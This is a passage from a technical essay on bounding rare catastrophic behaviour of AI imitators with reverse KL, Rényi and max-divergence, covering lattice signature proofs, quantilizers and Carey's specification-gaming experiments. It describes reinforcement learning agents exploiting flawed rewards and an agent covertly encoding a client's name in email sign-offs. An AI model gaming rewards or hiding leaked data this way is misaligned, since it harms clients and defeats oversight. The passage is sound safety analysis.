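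### Why the bound is logarithmic

The logarithm comes from the truncation inequality, q ≤ e^λ p + Q(L > λ). To use it, we need a limit on how often L exceeds λ, but reverse KL limits only the mean of L. A limit on the mean does restrict the tail, but to prove this we first have to show that negative values of L cannot cancel large positive ones.

Write r for the ratio Q(x)/P(x). Both distributions sum to 1, so adding 1 − r to each term changes nothing in total:

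KL(Q‖P) = Σ P(x) (r ln r − r + 1).

The expression in brackets is never negative, so no conversation can offset another. Where L exceeds λ, ln r exceeds λ as well, and the bracket is greater than r(λ − 1). The conversations in the tail therefore contribute at least (λ − 1) Q(L > λ) to the sum. For any λ above 1, this gives

Q(L > λ) ≤ ε/(λ − 1), and so q ≤ e^λ p + ε/(λ − 1).

At λ = 11, the first term is 0.006% and the second is 0.1%, for a total of 0.106%, which is a third above the exact limit. Raising λ reduces the second term only as fast as 1/λ, while the first term grows exponentially and reaches 1 when λ = ln(1/p). The useful range of λ therefore ends a little before ln(1/p), and the bound cannot fall below roughly ε/ln(1/p).

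The remaining third comes from treating every conversation in the tail as though its ratio were just above e^λ. The sharper inequality avoids this by using the total excess. In their paper on change-of-measure inequalities, Liu and colleagues prove it by the same merging of outcomes that gave the two-outcome inequality, using a function that is zero up to e^λ and then rises with slope 1. Take e^λ = 58,500. For every ratio r, the excess r − 58,500 is at most (r ln r − r + 1)/13.58, so the total excess is at most 0.01/13.58, or 0.074%. Adding the first term, 0.006%, gives the exact limit of 0.079% again.

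### What the human never does

A finite bound on reverse KL, even one of a thousand nats, guarantees that the imitator never does anything the human never does, because reverse KL would otherwise be infinite. Total variation and forward KL give no such guarantee unless the bound is zero.

Ke and colleagues use this property in the example of the tree in the road. Driving into the tree is improbable under the demonstrators, so reverse KL penalises it without limit. An imitator that minimises reverse KL therefore always passes on the left or always passes on the right. Leaving out the other half of what the demonstrators did adds at most a moderate penalty. In their experiments, too, imitators trained with reverse KL copied one of the demonstrators' ways of acting, while those trained with forward KL steered between them.

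The guarantee applies only to events that the teacher gives a probability of exactly zero. If the human would cause an event once in 10¹⁰⁰ conversations, a budget of 1 nat still allows the student to cause it in 0.45% of conversations. A language model's softmax function gives every token a positive probability, so a language model used as the teacher rules nothing out unless its developer has explicitly blocked certain outputs. With a human demonstrator, we can almost never know whether an action is impossible or very rare.

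### Who can obtain a reverse KL bound

A limit on reverse KL has to come from somewhere, and the student's divergence from the teacher depends on the teacher's probabilities for things the student does. Liu and colleagues, in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, work out how much data a learner needs to make it small. They consider a finite class Π of students, which need not contain a perfect copy of the teacher, and n complete conversations. With probability at least 1 − η, the student that the learner chooses satisfies

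KL(Q‖P) ≤ C_app × (the smallest KL(Q‖P) of any student in Π) + C_est × ln(|Π|/η)/n.

The approximation factor C_app measures how much worse the chosen student may be than the best one available. The estimation factor C_est sets how many conversations the learner needs.

The conversations may come from students that the learner picks as it goes (online) or from the teacher (offline). At each step, the teacher may reveal its probabilities for all possible actions (full feedback) or only for the action taken (action feedback). Together, these options give four settings.

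Both factors depend on how far a student can diverge from the teacher. The weaker of two assumptions concerns K, the sum over one conversation of the reverse KL between the student's and the teacher's next-action probabilities. By the chain rule, the mean of K over the student's conversations equals the reverse KL between the two distributions over whole conversations. Liu and colleagues assume that, for every student, the mean of K² is at most B times the mean of K, which prevents a few conversations with very large K from dominating the mean. The stronger assumption is that no student makes any conversation more than e^(B∞) times as likely as the teacher does. It implies the weaker one with B = 4(B∞ + 1).

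| Who writes the conversations | What the teacher reveals | Assumption | C_app | C_est |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students or teacher | All probabilities | Second moment, B | order B | order B |
| Teacher | Probability of the action taken | Likelihood ratio, B∞ | order B∞ | order B∞ |
| Students | Probability of the action taken | Likelihood ratio, B∞ | not given | at least order B∞ × m/ln(em) |

In the last row, m is the smallest of the number of actions, the number of students and e^(B∞). Liu and colleagues prove that the first two rows are the best possible. In the worst case, a learner that keeps C_est at that order cannot avoid a C_app of the same order.

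The penalty in the last row arises because a student's own actions may never show what the teacher prefers. If the teacher strongly favours one action out of many, the student has to try actions one by one to find it, whereas one conversation written by the teacher probably contains it. With 50,000 possible tokens, and with the class and B∞ large enough not to matter, the factor m/ln(em) is about 4,200.

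Full feedback helps with rare events. A teacher that leaks once in a billion conversations will almost certainly never leak in the data, but the developer can read its probability of leaking wherever a leak is possible. Suppose that K is at most 1 nat for every student, so that B = 1, and that ln(|Π|/η) is 100. Ignoring constant factors, 10,000 conversations reduce the reverse KL to 0.01 and the limit on q to 0.079%. Training on recordings alone takes about 250,000 conversations to reach the same limit on q, by Foster and colleagues' formula. The constants ignored in this comparison are large, since one step of Liu and colleagues' proof alone introduces a factor of 64.

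The likelihood-ratio assumption is much less helpful, because it already limits q to e^(B∞) p before any training. If some student in the class leaks in 1% of conversations, then B∞ must be at least ln(10⁷), or 16.1. The estimation factor therefore contains roughly the same logarithm as the denominator of the bound on q, so the two cancel. If no student leaks often, B∞ may be small, but then the assumption alone rules out the disaster.

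Current practice does not provide these guarantees either. Developers usually train each new student on conversations that earlier students wrote, and Liu and colleagues show that this can fail. In their example with two students, the bad one often steers into a situation that the good one would hardly ever reach but handles terribly. The good student therefore scores worse on the bad student's conversations, and the learner keeps the bad one. This happens with probability at least one in four, even after many conversations and however small the good student's own divergence is.

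In their remedy, the learner weights each partial conversation by the candidate's probability of reaching it divided by the probability under the student that wrote it, capped at 1. The learner also caps a candidate's total loss in one conversation at 1 nat. This second cap discards information about rare conversations with a very large loss. The second-moment assumption makes up for this but introduces the factor B. The algorithm keeps a separate weight for every student in the class, which is impossible for neural networks of realistic size, and Liu and colleagues leave practical versions to future work.

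### Why a human demonstrator is a poor teacher here

The sales representative's recordings contain actions but no probabilities, so they provide less information than action feedback. Liu and colleagues show that even action feedback from recorded conversations is not enough under the second-moment assumption. They construct two possible teachers, with n = 20,000 recordings of one action each and B = 1. Both teachers almost always take the same ordinary action, with the same probability. The first takes an unusual action X once in 80,000 times and practically never takes another, Y. The second takes Y once in 80,000 times and practically never takes X. With probability 78%, neither X nor Y appears in the recordings, and the learner has to guess which teacher it has. If it guesses wrong, its student takes an action once in 80,000 times that the teacher would practically never take, and the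 reverse KL is about 1 nat.

In theory, reverse KL can be bounded without any teacher's probabilities. Liu and colleagues show that, under the likelihood-ratio assumption, reverse KL is at most about B∞ times the squared Hellinger distance. Foster and colleagues proved that behaviour cloning limits that distance using recordings alone if the policy class contains the human's own policy. For rare events, however, combining the two results gains nothing. With a squared distance of 0.01 and B∞ = 20, reverse KL is at most 0.19 nats and q is at most 1.24%, which is worse than the 1.0% limit obtained directly from the Hellinger distance. With B∞ = 10, the combination limits q to 0.62%, but the assumption alone limits it to 0.0022%. No realistic set of recordings could show that the assumption is true for an action the human takes once in a billion conversations.

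Ke and colleagues estimate reverse KL from samples by training a second network to tell the imitator's actions from the demonstrator's. The estimate is a lower bound on a quantity that is itself a lower bound on the divergence between whole trajectories. An imitator can therefore score near zero while its true reverse KL is large, so the score is useful for training but cannot be used as ε in any of the bounds above. To minimise the reverse KL directly, they need an interactive expert, one who can state the probability of each action in any situation the imitator reaches.

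People cannot tell whether their probability of doing something is one in a billion or one in a million. This matters less than it might seem, because the bound depends on the logarithm of that probability. If a teacher reports 10⁻⁹ when the true value is 10⁻⁶, the limit on the student's probability at ε = 0.01 is 0.157% instead of 0.079%. The larger obstacle is having to ask teachers for a probability at every step of thousands of conversations.

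In practice, the teacher is another model, and p is that model's probability of leaking. If developers trained the teacher on the human's recordings, they can count only on a small forward KL between the human and the teacher. If that KL is 0.01 nats, the teacher may leak in up to 0.995% of conversations. A student within 0.01 nats of that teacher in reverse KL may then leak in up to about 2.7%.

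## A cryptographic sampler close in Rényi divergence: the power-law bound

Rényi divergence of order above 1 averages a power of the likelihood ratio, whereas reverse KL averages its logarithm, L, so a few enormous values count for much more in the Rényi divergence. The limit on q shrinks as a power of p. If the human's probability p falls a thousandfold, the limit falls about thirtyfold at order 2 and five-hundredfold at order 10. Cryptographers use this bound to prove that small numerical errors in the random numbers behind a digital signature give an attacker almost no help.

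### From Hölder's inequality to the bound

Let D be a limit on D_α(Q‖P) over a whole conversation, for some order α above 1, and write r for the ratio Q/P. Hölder's inequality states that for any non-negative functions u and v,

Σ P u v ≤ (Σ P u^α)^(1/α) × (Σ P v^β)^(1/β), where β = α/(α − 1).

Take u = r, and let v be 1 for conversations in which the customer list leaks and 0 for all others. The left-hand side is then q. On the right, the definition of Rényi divergence makes the first factor at most e^(D(α−1)/α), and the second is p^((α−1)/α). Therefore

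q ≤ (p e^D)^((α−1)/α).

Atar and Merhav state the same inequality in logarithms and identify when it is exact. For a given human and event A, equality holds only when the imitator samples from the human's distribution conditioned on A, and so leaks the list every time. The bound is therefore loose for an imitator with a small budget, which leaks only occasionally.

Merging all conversations into "leak" and "no leak" gives the exact limit:

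q^α p^(1−α) + (1 − q)^α (1 − p)^(1−α) ≤ e^((α−1)D).

Dropping the second term on the left gives the power-law bound again. When D is small, that term is close to 1 and accounts for most of the right-hand side, so dropping it wastes most of the budget. At order 2 we can keep it and still get a simple formula. The quantity e^D − 1 is then the chi-squared divergence χ², which is the mean of (r − 1)² over what the human does, and the inequality rearranges to (q − p)² ≤ χ² p(1 − p). So

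q ≤ p + √(χ² p).

The table applies both forms to the running example, where p = 10⁻⁹ and D = 0.01.

| Order α | Power-law bound on q | Exact limit on q | Expected leaks in a million conversations, exact limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (reverse KL) | 1 | 8.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 795 |
| 1.5 | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 29 |
| 2 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.2 |
| 5 | 6.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.033 |
| 10 | 8.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.0063 |
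| 100 | 1.24 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.24 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.0012 |

At order 2, the chi-squared form is ten times tighter than the power-law bound. The company needs an order of about 2.4 to keep the expected number of leaks below one, and at order 10 the imitator leaks at most eight times as often as the human. As α approaches 1, the exponent (α − 1)/α goes to zero and the power-law bound allows any q, although the exact bound approaches the reverse KL figure. As α grows, the exponent approaches 1 and the power-law bound approaches the multiplicative bound, a constant times p.

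### The same budget at a higher order is harder to meet

The table alone is not a reason to choose a high order, because 0.01 nats at order 10 is a much stricter requirement than 0.01 nats at order 2. The imitator that reaches the order-2 limit leaks about three times in a million conversations, 3,171 times as often as the human. Its Rényi divergence of order 10 is about 6.7 nats, more than 600 times the 0.01-nat limit.

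Raising the order also tightens the requirement for an imitator with no large ratios anywhere. Atar and Merhav show that when r differs only slightly from 1 for every outcome, the divergence is approximately α/2 times the mean of (r − 1)², in the units used here. Going from order 2 to order 10 therefore multiplies the same imitator's divergence by about five, and keeping it at 0.01 means reducing every relative error by a factor of about 2.2.

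### Choosing the order for a given p

The bound holds at every order at once, so we can calculate it at each order for which we know the divergence and keep the lowest result. Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, work out which order that is. They consider the family of distributions P_α proportional to Q^α P^(1−α). At α = 0 this is the human, at α = 1 it is the imitator, and beyond 1 it exaggerates whatever distinguishes the imitator from the human. The best order is the one at which

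KL(P_α‖P) = ln(1/p),

and at that order the bound is q ≤ exp(−KL(P_α‖Q)).

The right-hand side of the first equation, ln(1/p), is the smallest reverse KL that could make the leak certain. For the sales representative it is 20.7 nats. Rarer events have a larger ln(1/p) and a higher best order. If the imitator's reverse KL exceeds ln(1/p), no order gives a useful bound.

Suppose the human's distribution is a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and the other distribution is the same curve with its centre shifted by 0.141. The reverse KL between them is 0.01 nats, and the Rényi divergence of order α is 0.01α. For an event with probability one in a billion under the human's curve, the best order solves 0.01α² = ln 10⁹ ≈ 20.7, so α is about 45. The event's probability q under the other curve is then at most 2.5 × 10⁻⁹. This bound is nearly exact, because the worst event of that rarity, the far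 tail about six standard deviations out, has probability 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ under the other curve.

No other measure gives as tight a bound for this pair. Total variation is 0.056, which allows q to be as high as 5.6%. Reverse KL limits q to 0.08%, and the power-law bound at order 2 limits it to 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Max-divergence is infinite because the ratio of the two curves grows without limit in the tail, so it gives no multiplicative bound.

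An imitator's L looks roughly like this if the imitator differs from the human by small amounts spread over many actions, but nothing like this if it usually copies the human and leaks in one situation.

Dupuis and colleagues studied how much the probability p of a rare event changes when a parameter of the model changes slightly. The standard tool, the Cramér–Rao inequality, corresponds to the chi-squared bound for an infinitesimal change. It limits the relative change in p, per unit change in the parameter, to √(1/p) times the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the whole distribution responds to the parameter. For p = 10⁻⁹ the factor √(1/p) is about 32,000, and Dupuis and colleagues call the result "rather useless". For a bell curve whose centre moves, the Rényi bound with the best order replaces this factor with √(2 ln(1/p)), or 6.4.

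To find the best order, we need to know the divergence at many orders. Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events*, say that a bound for rare events has to control all the moments of L. They therefore bound the divergence by a function of α instead of a single number. They choose that function as an assumption about the tails, because data rarely reveal them. One of their applications uses the failure times of 124 lithium-ion batteries, very few of which failed unusually early.

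### Rounding errors in a signature scheme

Cryptographers have a stronger starting point, since they know both distributions exactly. In a digital signature scheme, the holder of a secret key signs messages, and anyone can check the signatures with a public key. BLISS is a lattice-based signature scheme, which means its security rests on the difficulty of problems such as finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. It needs random integers from a bell-shaped distribution for every signature. An efficient method builds these integers from biased coin flips and reads the coins' probabilities from a small table. The table rounds each probability to b bits, so the signer samples from a distribution slightly different from the intended one.

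P is the distribution of everything the attacker sees when the coins are exact, Q is the same with rounded coins, and A is the event that the attacker forges a signature. The designer believes that p = P(A) is tiny and wants to conclude that q = Q(A) is tiny too. How tiny they must be depends on the attacker's running time. A scheme has 128-bit security if an attacker's running time divided by its chance of success is always at least 2¹²⁸, so an attacker that takes only a few steps may succeed with probability around 2⁻¹²⁸, and one that takes 2⁵⁶ steps with probability at most 2⁻⁷².

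Bai, Lepoint and colleagues (2018), in *Improved Security Proofs in Lattice-Based Cryptography*, calculate how many bits the table needs under different measures of closeness. A BLISS signature takes about 20,000 coin flips, so an attacker who obtains 2⁴² signatures sees the results of about 2⁵⁶ flips. Each flip adds up to 2^(−b−1) to the total variation distance. The bound is useful only if the total is smaller than the attacker's permitted chance of success. Keeping it to at most half that chance, 2⁻⁷³, requires b = 128. In general, this method needs as many bits of precision as the scheme has bits of security.

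Rounding changes each coin's probability by a factor of at most 1 + 2^(−b), which bounds the max-divergence (the Rényi divergence of infinite order). With b = 57, the product of 2⁵⁶ such factors is below 2, so rounding at most doubles the chance of forgery. At the same precision, the total variation bound shows only that rounding adds less than about 0.25 to that chance.

In an earlier analysis, Pöppelmann and colleagues use reverse KL and Pinsker's inequality. Because this combination gives weak bounds for rare events, they consider repeating the attack on fresh keys until the total running time is 2¹²⁸, by which point the chance of at least one forgery is over 63%. Pinsker's inequality works well for an event this likely, and 65 bits are enough. The drawback is that the repeated attack succeeds by forging a signature for any one of the keys, which is easier than attacking a chosen key.

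| Measure used in the proof | Bits needed, BLISS-I (128-bit security) | Bits needed, BLISS-IV (192-bit security) |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 128 | 192 |
| Reverse KL, repeated attack | 65 | 97 |
| Max-divergence, 2⁴² signatures | 57 | 57 |
| Max-divergence, 2⁵⁰ signatures | 65 | 65 |
| Max-divergence, 2⁶⁴ signatures | 79 | 79 |

The max-divergence figures depend on how many signatures the attacker collects, not on the security level. Bai and colleagues consider a limit on that number realistic because one 3.4 GHz processor would need more than 17 years to produce 2⁴² signatures. With 2⁶⁴ signatures, reverse KL gives the lower requirement for BLISS-I.

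Finite orders can need even less precision, because the rounding error enters the divergence squared. By Bai and colleagues' approximation, a flip with relative error 2^(−b) adds about (α/2) × 2^(−2b) nats to the divergence of order α. At order 2, 29 bits of precision keep the total over 2⁵⁶ flips to a quarter of a nat, but the bound takes the square root of p. An attacker whose chance is 2⁻⁷³ against exact coins might then have a chance of about 2⁻³⁶ against rounded ones, so the proof loses half of the scheme's security. At order 128, 32 bits of precision give the same quarter of a nat, and the bound raises p to the power 127/128, which loses only about half a bit of security. The total loss is about one bit, with a quarter of the precision that total variation requires.

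Takashima and Takayasu (2015) point out that earlier proofs lost security by fixing the order at two, and they instead set the order according to the attacker's chance of success.

The choice of order also affects Falcon, a signature scheme that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology selected for standardisation in 2022. Gajland, Janneck and Kiltz (2024) explain in *A Closer Look at Falcon* that the standard security proof for schemes of this type fails for Falcon. One step of the proof replaces a uniformly random value with a simulated one, and at Falcon's settings the total variation distance between their distributions can be as large as 2⁻³⁴ each time. They use a Rényi argument for this step instead and prove the security of a slightly modified version of Falcon.

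The power-law bound rearranges to show what such an argument costs. The logarithm of q/p is at most

D_α + ln(1/q)/(α − 1).

The first term grows with the order and the second shrinks. Falcon's designers recommend an order of twice the security level, or 512 for the larger of its two versions. Gajland and colleagues find that the proof then loses 60 bits of security, and that a better choice of order reduces the loss to 16. For the smaller version, which has a target of 120 bits, they can prove 100 bits if the attacker sees 2⁶⁴ signatures and 118 bits if it sees 2⁵⁷. These figures leave out a further factor of about 2⁹⁶, which they regard as an artefact of the proof technique. They know of no attack that exploits the gap. *Revisiting the Concrete Security of Falcon-type Signatures* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an analysis that removes the loss for both versions.

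### What an imitator of a human would need

Compressing a language model is much like rounding the coin table. Suppose that in every context, the compressed copy gives every possible next token a probability within 0.1% of the original's, in relative terms. Over a conversation of 1,000 tokens, the total variation bound adds up to 50%. The multiplicative bound allows the copy to leak at most 1.001¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7 times as often as the original. The power-law bound is tightest at an order of about 200, where it lowers that limit to 1.23 times. It is lower because the errors are very unlikely to go in the same direction for all 1,000 tokens.

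This guarantee compares one model with another. Recordings of a human are not enough to give an imitator the same guarantee, because they cannot establish that its reverse KL is small, and its Rényi divergence of order above 1 is at least as large as its reverse KL.

As with reverse KL, it does not help to assume that no conversation is more than e^B times as likely under the imitator as under the human. The chi-squared divergence is then at most about e^B times the squared Hellinger distance H², so the chi-squared bound becomes approximately q ≤ p + √(e^B p × H²). The square root is the geometric mean of e^B p, the limit the assumption gives before any training, and H², roughly the limit the Hellinger distance gives by itself. A geometric mean lies between its two numbers, so the combined bound cannot improve on the smaller of the two.

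If the teacher is a model, the developer can calculate L for every conversation the student writes and use the average of e^((α−1)L) to estimate the divergence. The estimate is unreliable when most of the divergence comes from rare leaks. For the student that reaches the order-2 limit, nearly all of the 0.01 nats comes from the three conversations in a million that leak, each of which adds 3,171 to the sum. A test of 100,000 conversations contains no leak 73% of the time, and the estimate is then close to zero. At order 10, the student that reaches the limit leaks in six conversations in a billion, and a test of 100 million conversations would miss every leak more than half the time. A developer who wants a Rényi guarantee for rare events therefore has to derive it from how the student was built, as the cryptographers do with their table of coins.

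## A quantilizer: the multiplicative bound

At infinite order, the power-law bound becomes a constant times p. If the max-divergence D_∞(Q‖P), the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio, is at most D, then for every event A

q ≤ e^D p.

If the human is a thousand times more careful, the limit is now a thousand times lower. In the running example, with p = 10⁻⁹ and D = 0.01, the limit on q is 1.01 × 10⁻⁹. Over a million conversations, the company should expect at most 1% more leaks than the human would cause.

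### Why nothing weaker will do

We have already seen one half of the proof. If every trajectory's ratio is at most some limit, summing over the trajectories in A shows that q/p is at most the same limit.

The converse also holds. Suppose q ≤ e^D p for every event. A single trajectory x is an event, so Q(x) ≤ e^D P(x) for each x, and the max-divergence is at most D. If the outcomes are continuous, each one may have probability zero, so we instead use the set of all outcomes whose density ratio exceeds e^D. If this set had positive probability under Q, that probability would be more than e^D times its probability under P, which contradicts the assumption.

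A multiplicative guarantee that covers every event is therefore equivalent to a limit on the likelihood ratio. If no event can become more than ten times likelier, then neither can any individual trajectory, so a measurement can support the guarantee only if it bounds the ratio on every trajectory.

Multiplying Q(x) ≤ e^D P(x) by any nonnegative cost c(x) and summing over x also shows that the imitator's expected cost is at most e^D times the human's. This holds even if we don't know c or how large it can get.

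### The relaxed form and its floor

A limit on every ratio is strict, and one freak trajectory can break it. Researchers in differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics without exposing anyone's record, met the same difficulty. Their programs add random noise to each answer, and the standard limits how much the distribution of answers may change when one person's record changes. *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (2024) explains that the pure version of the standard limits the max-divergence, while the approximate version allows a small exception, δ. For an imitator the approximate version reads

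q ≤ e^D p + δ for every event.

The smallest δ that works for a given D is the largest value of Q(A) − e^D P(A) over all events A. *Information Contraction under (ε,δ)-Differentially Private Mechanisms* (2026) calls this the hockey-stick divergence. It equals the total excess from the sharper truncation inequality.

The relaxed form can bound some pairs of distributions that the pure form cannot. The two bell curves whose centres lie 0.141 apart have an infinite max-divergence, but with D = 0.84, δ is only 5 × 10⁻¹¹. The bound for a one-in-a-billion event is then 2.4 × 10⁻⁹, which is the exact worst case. *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* notes that the full set of valid values of D and δ is equivalent to a full description of how well a statistical test can tell the two distributions apart. That set therefore gives the largest possible q for every p.

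With a single pair (D, δ), the additive problem returns. If D = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁴, the limit on q is about one in ten thousand, whether the human leaks once in a billion conversations or never. At D = 0 the relaxed form is the total variation bound, and raising D does not lower the floor of δ.

The same paper advises privacy engineers to make δ very small and says that a relatively large D can still be useful. This also applies to the sales representative, where a factor of 100 with no floor gives a bound of 10⁻⁷, while a floor of 10⁻⁴ with no factor gives a bound a thousand times worse.

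### Sampling from the best hundredth

A quantilizer's bound can multiply the human's probability of a catastrophe by a large factor, but it has no additive floor. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in 2015 for agents whose utility function leaves out some of what their designers care about. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, suggests starting with the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely the human is to take them. The agent ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the top-ranked ones that make up a fraction f of the human's probability, and samples from them in the human's proportions. It is a pure imitator at f = 100% and becomes an optimiser restricted to things the human might do as f shrinks towards zero.

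Every action in the top fraction has its probability divided by f, and every other action drops to zero. Where the cut falls in the middle of a common action, that action gets only the leftover probability, which is never more than P/f. No ratio exceeds 1/f, so

q ≤ p/f.

Let an action be a complete plan for one conversation that specifies a reply to anything the client might write. At f = 1% the limit on q is 10⁻⁷. Over a million conversations the expected number of leaks is at most 0.1, compared with 0.001 for the human. If leaking the list earns the most revenue, as in the earlier example of the optimised sales agent, q equals this limit because every leaking plan ranks in the top 1%.

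The other measures give much weaker guarantees for this quantilizer. It samples from the human's distribution conditioned on the plan ranking in the top 1%, so its reverse KL is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. Van Erven and Harremoës show that the Rényi divergence of a conditioned distribution has this same value at every order. The table gives the guarantee a developer could derive from each measure alone.

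| Measure | Distance from the human | Limit on q | Expected leaks in a million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.99 | 99% | 990,000 |
| Forward KL | infinite | none | 1,000,000 |
| Reverse KL | 4.6 nats | 25% | 249,000 |
| Rényi, order 2 | 4.6 nats | 0.031% | 315 |
| Max-divergence | 4.6 nats | 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 |

Forward KL is infinite because the quantilizer gives zero probability to actions that make up 99% of the human's distribution. By that measure and by total variation, it is about as far from the human as a policy can be, yet the upper bound on its leak rate is a hundred thousand times lower than the bound for an imitator within 0.01 in total variation. The quantilizer's bound follows from its construction, so nobody has to estimate a divergence. It does require sampling from the human's own distribution, because the bound for a quantilizer built on an imperfect imitator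 is a multiple of the imitator's leak rate, not the human's.

### The best of n samples

No program can rank every plan a human might think of, but it can draw n plans from the base distribution, score them and carry out the best. The chosen plan can be a leak only if at least one of the n plans is a leak, which has probability at most np. Best-of-n sampling therefore multiplies the probability of any event by at most n, so its max-divergence from the base distribution is at most ln n. With 100 plans, q is at most 10⁻⁷, the same limit as at f = 1%. The bound doesn't depend on how plans are scored, so it holds even if leaks get the highest scores.

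Picking the best of 100 drafts selects slightly less strongly than the 1% quantilizer. The best draft falls in the human's top 1% only 63% of the time, and the method's reverse KL is 3.6 nats, compared with 4.6 for the quantilizer. Drawing n drafts and picking one at random from the best k imitates the quantilizer more closely. The expected number of leaking drafts is np, and the program picks each with probability at most 1/k, so it leaks with probability at most (n/k)p. Choosing among the best 10 of 1,000 drafts again gives a factor of 100.

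The LessWrong overview *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more a theoretical tool than a practical design. That seems too pessimistic for moderate fractions, because anyone with a model and a scoring function can run best-of-n sampling. It is much harder to get a base distribution in which disasters are known to be rare.

### The best policy when the cost is unknown

Taylor also showed that quantilizing is optimal in the following setting. Each action has a cost that the utility function omits. The designer knows only that this cost is never negative, and wants the agent's expected cost to be at most t times the human's, whatever the cost function is.

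If the agent takes some action more than t times as often as the human does, it violates the requirement for a cost function that puts all the cost on that action. The agent can therefore give each action at most t times its human probability. To earn as much utility as possible within these limits, the agent should give the best action its maximum probability, then the next best, and continue until the probabilities add up to 1. That happens when the chosen actions have a total human probability of 1/t, and the resulting policy is the quantilizer with f = 1/t.

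Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates the result as a guarantee on true performance, the sum of an explicit reward and a hidden one. If the hidden reward is never positive and averages at least −k for the human, the quantilizer's true performance is at least its average explicit reward minus k/f. With the right choice of f, no other strategy has a better guarantee.

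A quantilizer can have a worse guarantee than plain imitation. Suppose a leak does a billion units of harm, so that k = 1 for the sales representative. The 1% quantilizer may then do up to 100 units of hidden harm per conversation on average, so its guarantee is better than imitation's only if the best 1% of the human's conversations bring in at least 99 units more than the average. If the reward varies little between conversations, imitation is the better choice. Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) observes that full optimisation could be worthwhile only if the reward rose faster than 1/f as f shrank.

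Carey's post also warns about a common compromise, maximising the reward plus a bonus for actions the human is likely to take. Such an agent tends to settle on one action. If the human takes that action one time in a million, the agent multiplies its probability by a million, and the action's contribution to the expected hidden cost grows by the same factor.

When the hidden reward can be positive, the human's small average loss may be the net result of larger losses and gains, and a quantilizer can keep the actions with hidden losses and drop those with hidden gains. If hidden gains can reach c per action, the guarantee worsens by a further (1 − f)c/f. If they have no upper limit, only exact imitation has a guarantee. Carey proves that if the hidden losses are limited but the gains are not, either pure imitation or pure optimisation has the best guarantee.

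These results arise because the multiplicative bound limits how much likelier an event becomes but hardly limits how much rarer it becomes. Suppose that the representative warns clients about a known defect in 90% of conversations, and that the warnings lose sales. The 1% quantilizer may never give the warning. The bound permits this because the human omits the warning 10% of the time. If the human omitted it only once in a billion conversations, the quantilizer would omit it at most once in ten million. MIRI mentions a related weakness: quantilizers do badly when ordinary human actions tend to have very high or very low value. The human's gains and losses may cancel out, but k/f applies only to the losses.

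### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a reward that an agent could exploit. In a driving task, the goal was for a car in a valley to reach a finishing line on the hill, but the reward was how far to the right the car was. In a hopping task, the goal was for a one-legged robot to travel far without falling, but the reward was how far it leaned forward. In a pinball video game, the reward was the score, but the true objective was the score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, a trick that raises the score indefinitely.

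He collected recordings of people playing: 901 for the car, 3,835 for the robot and 380 for pinball. To build a quantilizer, he ranked the recordings by the flawed reward and trained a neural network to copy those in the top fraction. He compared it with a network that copied all the recordings and a reinforcement learning agent that maximised the flawed reward, with five training runs for each method. His description of the methods mentions fractions from 12.5% to 50%, but the results also cover 10% and 1%.

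In all three tasks the reinforcement learning agent earned a high flawed reward but performed badly on the true one, and the quantilizers did better. The 1% quantilizer was clearly better than the imitator in the hopping task, where larger fractions made little difference. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator in the other two tasks. Only pinball met the conditions of the theorem, because its hidden reward is never positive.

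One plausible reason is a shortage of data. One per cent of 380 recorded games is about four, and a network trained to copy four games may not resemble the human's top 1%. The experiments are also small by current standards, and they measured average performance. Five runs per method are too few to test whether the probability of a one-in-a-billion event stays below one in ten million.

### Sequences of decisions

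When a quantilizer samples from the top 1% at each decision in a long task, the factors of 100 multiply. After five decisions the combined factor is 100⁵, or ten billion. For an event with p = 10⁻⁹, the bound is then 10, which guarantees nothing because a probability is never more than 1.

The multiplication is dangerous when harm depends on a combination of actions. Suppose the representative ends emails with "Best regards" or "Kind regards" equally often, and a competitor posing as a client receives them. At f = 50%, an agent can choose the sign-off freely each time. Five sign-offs encode a letter, so 100 emails can spell out a 20-letter name, such as the company's largest customer. Each sign-off is at most twice as likely as under the human, but the agent produces the whole sequence every time, while the human would produce it with a probability of about 10⁻³⁰.

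A designer can avoid this by quantilizing the whole sequence as one decision. Any event is at most 100 times as common in the best 1% of complete deployments as in the human's deployments overall. One in a thousand of the human's deployments includes a leak, so the probability that this agent's deployment includes one is at most 10%. But the agent can't improve much on the human, because the factor of 100 now applies to a million conversations together.

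Quantilizing each conversation separately gives the same 10% limit for ordinary leaks, because the expected number of leaks is at most 0.1, and it allows far more selection. It assumes that the harm in each conversation arises within that conversation, which is false for the sign-off code, and that earlier choices don't create situations in which the human would leak more often.

LessWrong lists a 2018 version by Vanessa Kosoy that falls between these two approaches. It applies to a Markov decision process, a model in which a system moves between a finite number of states depending on the agent's actions. The hidden penalty belongs to states and adds up over time, with later times counting less. For each policy, we can calculate the share of discounted time it spends in each state. The quantilal policy maximises

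average reward − η × (the largest ratio of the agent's share of time in a state to the human's),

where η limits the human's own expected penalty. The formula has the same form as reward minus k/f, and the largest ratio is again the exponential of a max-divergence, now between shares of time.

The agent cannot sample the top 1% of states directly, because its actions only influence which states it reaches. If each step counts less than the one before by a constant factor, some optimal policy depends only on the current state, and linear programming can find it in polynomial time. A quantilal policy may have to randomise, which is never necessary in ordinary optimisation. The model does not cover harm from combinations such as the sign-off code unless each state records the whole history, which makes the number of states enormous.

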